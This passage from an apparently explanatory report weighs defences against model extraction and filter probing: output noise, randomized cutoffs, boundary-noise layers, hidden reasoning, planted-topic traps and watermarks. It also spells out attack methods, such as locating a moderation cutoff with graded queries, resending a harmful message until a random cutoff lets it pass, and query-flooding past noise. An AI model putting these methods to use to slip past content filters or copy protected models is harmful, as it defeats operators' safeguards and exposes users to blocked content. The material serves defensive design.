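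The bank could round incomes to the nearest $1,000 before choosing the noise, so that applications with similar incomes usually get the same noise. The questioner would then need applications from many income bands and could fit a curve through their scores. If the noise changed so slowly with income that nobody could average it out, the bank would in effect be running a slightly different model. A questioner could map that model's boundary just as easily, and that boundary would decide real applications.

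Noise in yes-or-no answers involves a similar trade-off. If a service flips a share f of its labels independently at random, each label carries at most

1 + f × log2(f) + (1 − f) × log2(1 − f) bits

| Share of labels flipped | Most information per label | Labels needed to match one exact label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 bits | at least 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | at least 3.6 |
| 48% | 0.0012 bits | at least 870 |
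| 50% | none | no number is enough |

Flipping 5% of the labels changes 5% of honest customers' decisions but barely slows someone probing the model. The labels reveal nothing only when 50% are flipped, and by then they are useless to customers too. Noise can therefore increase the number of queries inference takes, but it can't prevent inference while the answers are still useful.

### Random thresholds

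A filter's operator can also pick the cutoff at random for each message, say between 0.65 and 0.75. A questioner who knows the width of that range can estimate its centre from n messages that score at the centre, with a standard error of 0.05/√n. Finding the centre to within 0.01 (two standard errors) then takes about 100 queries, compared with seven for a fixed cutoff.

If the cutoff is redrawn for each query, a user can resend a harmful message that scores near the cutoff until it gets through. A message scored 0.72 has a 30% chance of getting through on one attempt, but a 97% chance of getting through at least once in ten. If each account instead keeps one randomly drawn cutoff, resending the message doesn't help, but seven queries are enough to find that account's cutoff.

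### Noise only near the boundary

In 2019, Zheng and colleagues proposed the boundary differentially private layer, which identifies inputs close to the decision boundary and randomly flips some of their labels. It leaves all other labels unchanged, so it adds noise only where boundary searches need accurate answers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) describes the aim as making all inputs near the boundary indistinguishable from one another.

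Suppose an observer initially thinks the true labels of any two inputs in this zone are equally likely to match or differ. The definition requires that, after the observer sees the two returned labels, the odds of a match still lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. A smaller ε means the labels reveal less.

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on models trained on mushroom descriptions and census records. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) reports that they used a zone reaching 0.125 from the boundary, an ε of 0.01 and a flip probability of 0.48. Two returned labels match with probability 0.52² + 0.48² = 0.5008 if the true labels match, and 2 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.4992 if they differ. Seeing two matching labels therefore raises the odds that the true labels match from 1 to only about 1.003, within the permitted 1.010.

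The accuracy lost depends on how many honest inputs fall in the zone near the boundary. Suppose 10% do, and the original model gets 70% of those right. After flipping, it gets 0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.48, or 50.8%, of them right. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.9 percentage points, but all the harm falls on people in the zone, whose decisions are now little better than chance. They can reapply until they succeed if the service redraws the noise each time, but if the noise is fixed, an applicant who gets a wrong answer will get it every time.

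The layer slows a patient questioner but doesn't stop one. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) reports that the extraction rate in Zheng and colleagues' own experiments came close to 90% with a large number of queries. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) notes that a later query-flooding attack defeats the layer unless the service stores its answers. If each answer is flipped independently with 48% probability, a majority vote needs about 4,100 repeats of a query to be right 99.5% of the time. A ten-step search inside the zone would take about 41,000 queries and cost about $4 at the Amazon price used earlier.

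A questioner can also find the boundary by locating the edges of the zone. Labels vary inside the zone but not outside it, and a straight boundary runs exactly midway between the two edges. Inside the zone, ten queries at one point all return the same label only about 0.2% of the time, so two ten-step searches, with ten queries per step, could find both edges in about 200 queries. Storing answers doesn't prevent this, because the questioner can query ten nearby points instead of repeating one query ten times.

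*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) defends regression models, which predict numbers, against flooding by varying the privacy budget, and therefore the amount of noise added. If the amount of noise depends on a customer's past queries, the operator still has to recognise when several accounts belong to the same person.

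### Protecting hidden reasoning

Operators of language models can also withhold the reasoning behind an answer. On November 20, 2026, OpenAI published its own measurements of how well it protects this reasoning. The company trains its models to refuse to reveal it, and uses classifiers to check incoming requests and outgoing data, including what a model passes to other tools. In the GPT-6.2 models, the API ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. The API discards the reasoning that followed a message if someone rewrites that message, and older models with weaker protections can't read the GPT-6.2 models' hidden reasoning, as OKDIARIO reported.

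OpenAI tested these protections with automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses. The table lists the average success rates for six attacking models. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* also reported these rates.

| Reasoning the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

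The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% overstates the improvement, because attackers can choose the easier target. Their best success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, a factor of 60. At these rates, the number of attempts needed to recover 5,000 pieces of reasoning rose from about 9,300 to about 560,000, which is still far fewer than the 190 million exchanges in the campaigns Anthropic described in September. The real number may differ, because these are the company's own tests and one attempt may involve several requests.

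Even perfectly hiding a model's reasoning wouldn't stop copying. In OpenAI's comparison of two student models, described earlier, the one trained without the exact reasoning did better at smaller computing budgets.

Hiding reasoning also harms honest users. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an automated process did. Reasoning isn't always reliable, but O’Shei says it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it may let a faulty process run longer.

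*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a compromise between showing the full reasoning and showing only a brief summary. A small model removes the self-talk from the reasoning and reorders its intermediate conclusions. The rewritten text keeps most of the information for readers, but student models of several sizes learned less from it.

### Altering answers to suspected copiers

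American security agencies have advised AI companies to go further and subtly change their answers to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer could then get a wrong answer without knowing it. The detector in the earlier example flagged about 1,000 honest customers along with 95 extractors. A hospital among those honest customers would be worse off with an altered answer than with a refusal, which it could at least appeal.

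In *Let Them Steal* (June 2026), Dai and Dong try to avoid this by giving suspects true but useless facts. In medicine, these include facts about obsolete ideas, such as the theory that imbalances in bodily fluids cause disease. They kept a topic only if training a test model on it improved the model's benchmark results by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In each of the two fields they detail, medicine and finance, they linked 1,500 topics so that each answer mentions three other topics.

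A detector scores each session on the length of its queries, its use of words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the querying has lasted. Once the score passes a threshold, the service adds a remark about a planted topic to each answer. Many extraction programs choose their next question from names in earlier answers, so they follow the remark and use up their limited queries on planted topics. In a 200-query test in the medical domain, over 90% of the queries sent after detection were about planted topics.

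Dai and Dong used 500 queries to train copies of GPT-4.1 and measured how often the copies agreed with it on five medical, financial and legal benchmarks.

| Defence | Average agreement | Loss for honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0% |
| PRADA, with usage limits after detection | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| Watermark | 43.1% | 4.8% |
| Noisy answers | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| HoneypotNet, an earlier trap | 42.4% | 1.5% |
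| Planted topics | 37.8% | 0% |

On medical questions, a copier facing the planted topics did worse with 1,000 queries (57.2% agreement) than one facing no defense did with 500 (62.3%). But when the copier split 500 queries over 20 sessions, the effect on these questions fell from 8.2 percentage points to 1.1, which was smaller than the uncertainty. Copiers with a fixed list of questions lost almost nothing. The method would therefore probably do little against campaigns that send prepared prompts from hundreds of accounts.

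The 0% loss for honest users is also less certain than it looks. The detector flagged none of 8,242 harmless questions, but these came from the benchmarks, not from real customers' sessions. In a separate test of heavy legitimate users, the 95th percentile score was at most 0.57, so up to 5% of scores could have exceeded the threshold of 0.6. The detector's formula also uses the copier's total query budget, which a real operator would have to guess. A wrongly flagged medical student would still get correct answers, but they would include irrelevant remarks about obsolete medicine.

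### Proving a copy afterwards

Watermarks and fingerprints help an operator show that someone has copied a model, but they don't prevent the copying. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's answers that a student model may learn. For example, a service can use a secret key to mark half the vocabulary at each step and slightly favour the marked tokens. If a suspected copy uses marked tokens 52% of the time over 10,000 tokens, that is four standard errors above the expected 50%. If the tokens were independent, chance would produce such a result about once in 30,000 tests. Tokens in ordinary text aren't fully independent, so false alarms are more common and give the accused company grounds to deny copying.

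A fingerprint relies on the same kind of unusual errors that can identify the model behind a service. If a suspect model repeats many of them, it was probably trained on the original's answers. But the match doesn't show how the suspect model's developer got those answers, which could have come from a reseller or a public website. Someone copying a model can also weaken a watermark by rewording the answers before training on them. Neither fingerprints nor watermarks hide a threshold or a model's size.

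### A choice for one moderation service

Suppose a moderation service checks 100,000 messages a day and blocks those that score 0.70 or more. It reports every score to four decimal places. About 2,000 messages a day score between 0.65 and 0.75, spread evenly. The operator wants to hinder anyone trying to find the cutoff with a graded series of messages or measure how much a single word changes a score.

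| Setting | Queries to find the cutoff within 0.01 | Queries to measure one word's effect within 0.01 | Decisions changed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores to four decimal places | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Labels only | 7 | about 14 | 0 |
| Labels only, cutoff drawn between 0.65 and 0.75 for each message | about 100 | about 400 | about 500 |

A random cutoff would offer less protection than it appears to, because 400 queries would cost only four cents at a hundredth of a cent each. It would also make the service block about 250 messages a day that it used to allow and allow about 250 that it used to block. A limit of 1,000 queries a day wouldn't prevent any of these measurements.

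The operator should therefore return only labels to ordinary accounts and give verified moderators scores rounded to one decimal place, so they can still sort their queues. Ordinary accounts would then need about seven times as many queries to measure a word's effect on the score, but the restriction does not hide the cutoff.

The operator could reduce the harm from a known cutoff by lowering it to 0.675. Like the random cutoff, this changes about 500 decisions a day, but every change blocks a message that used to get through, and it still helps if people learn the new cutoff. If 60% of those messages are harmless, about 300 users a day would need a quick way to appeal, compared with about 150 under the random cutoff. An operator who can't handle that many appeals should keep the cutoff at 0.70 and accept that some people will find it.
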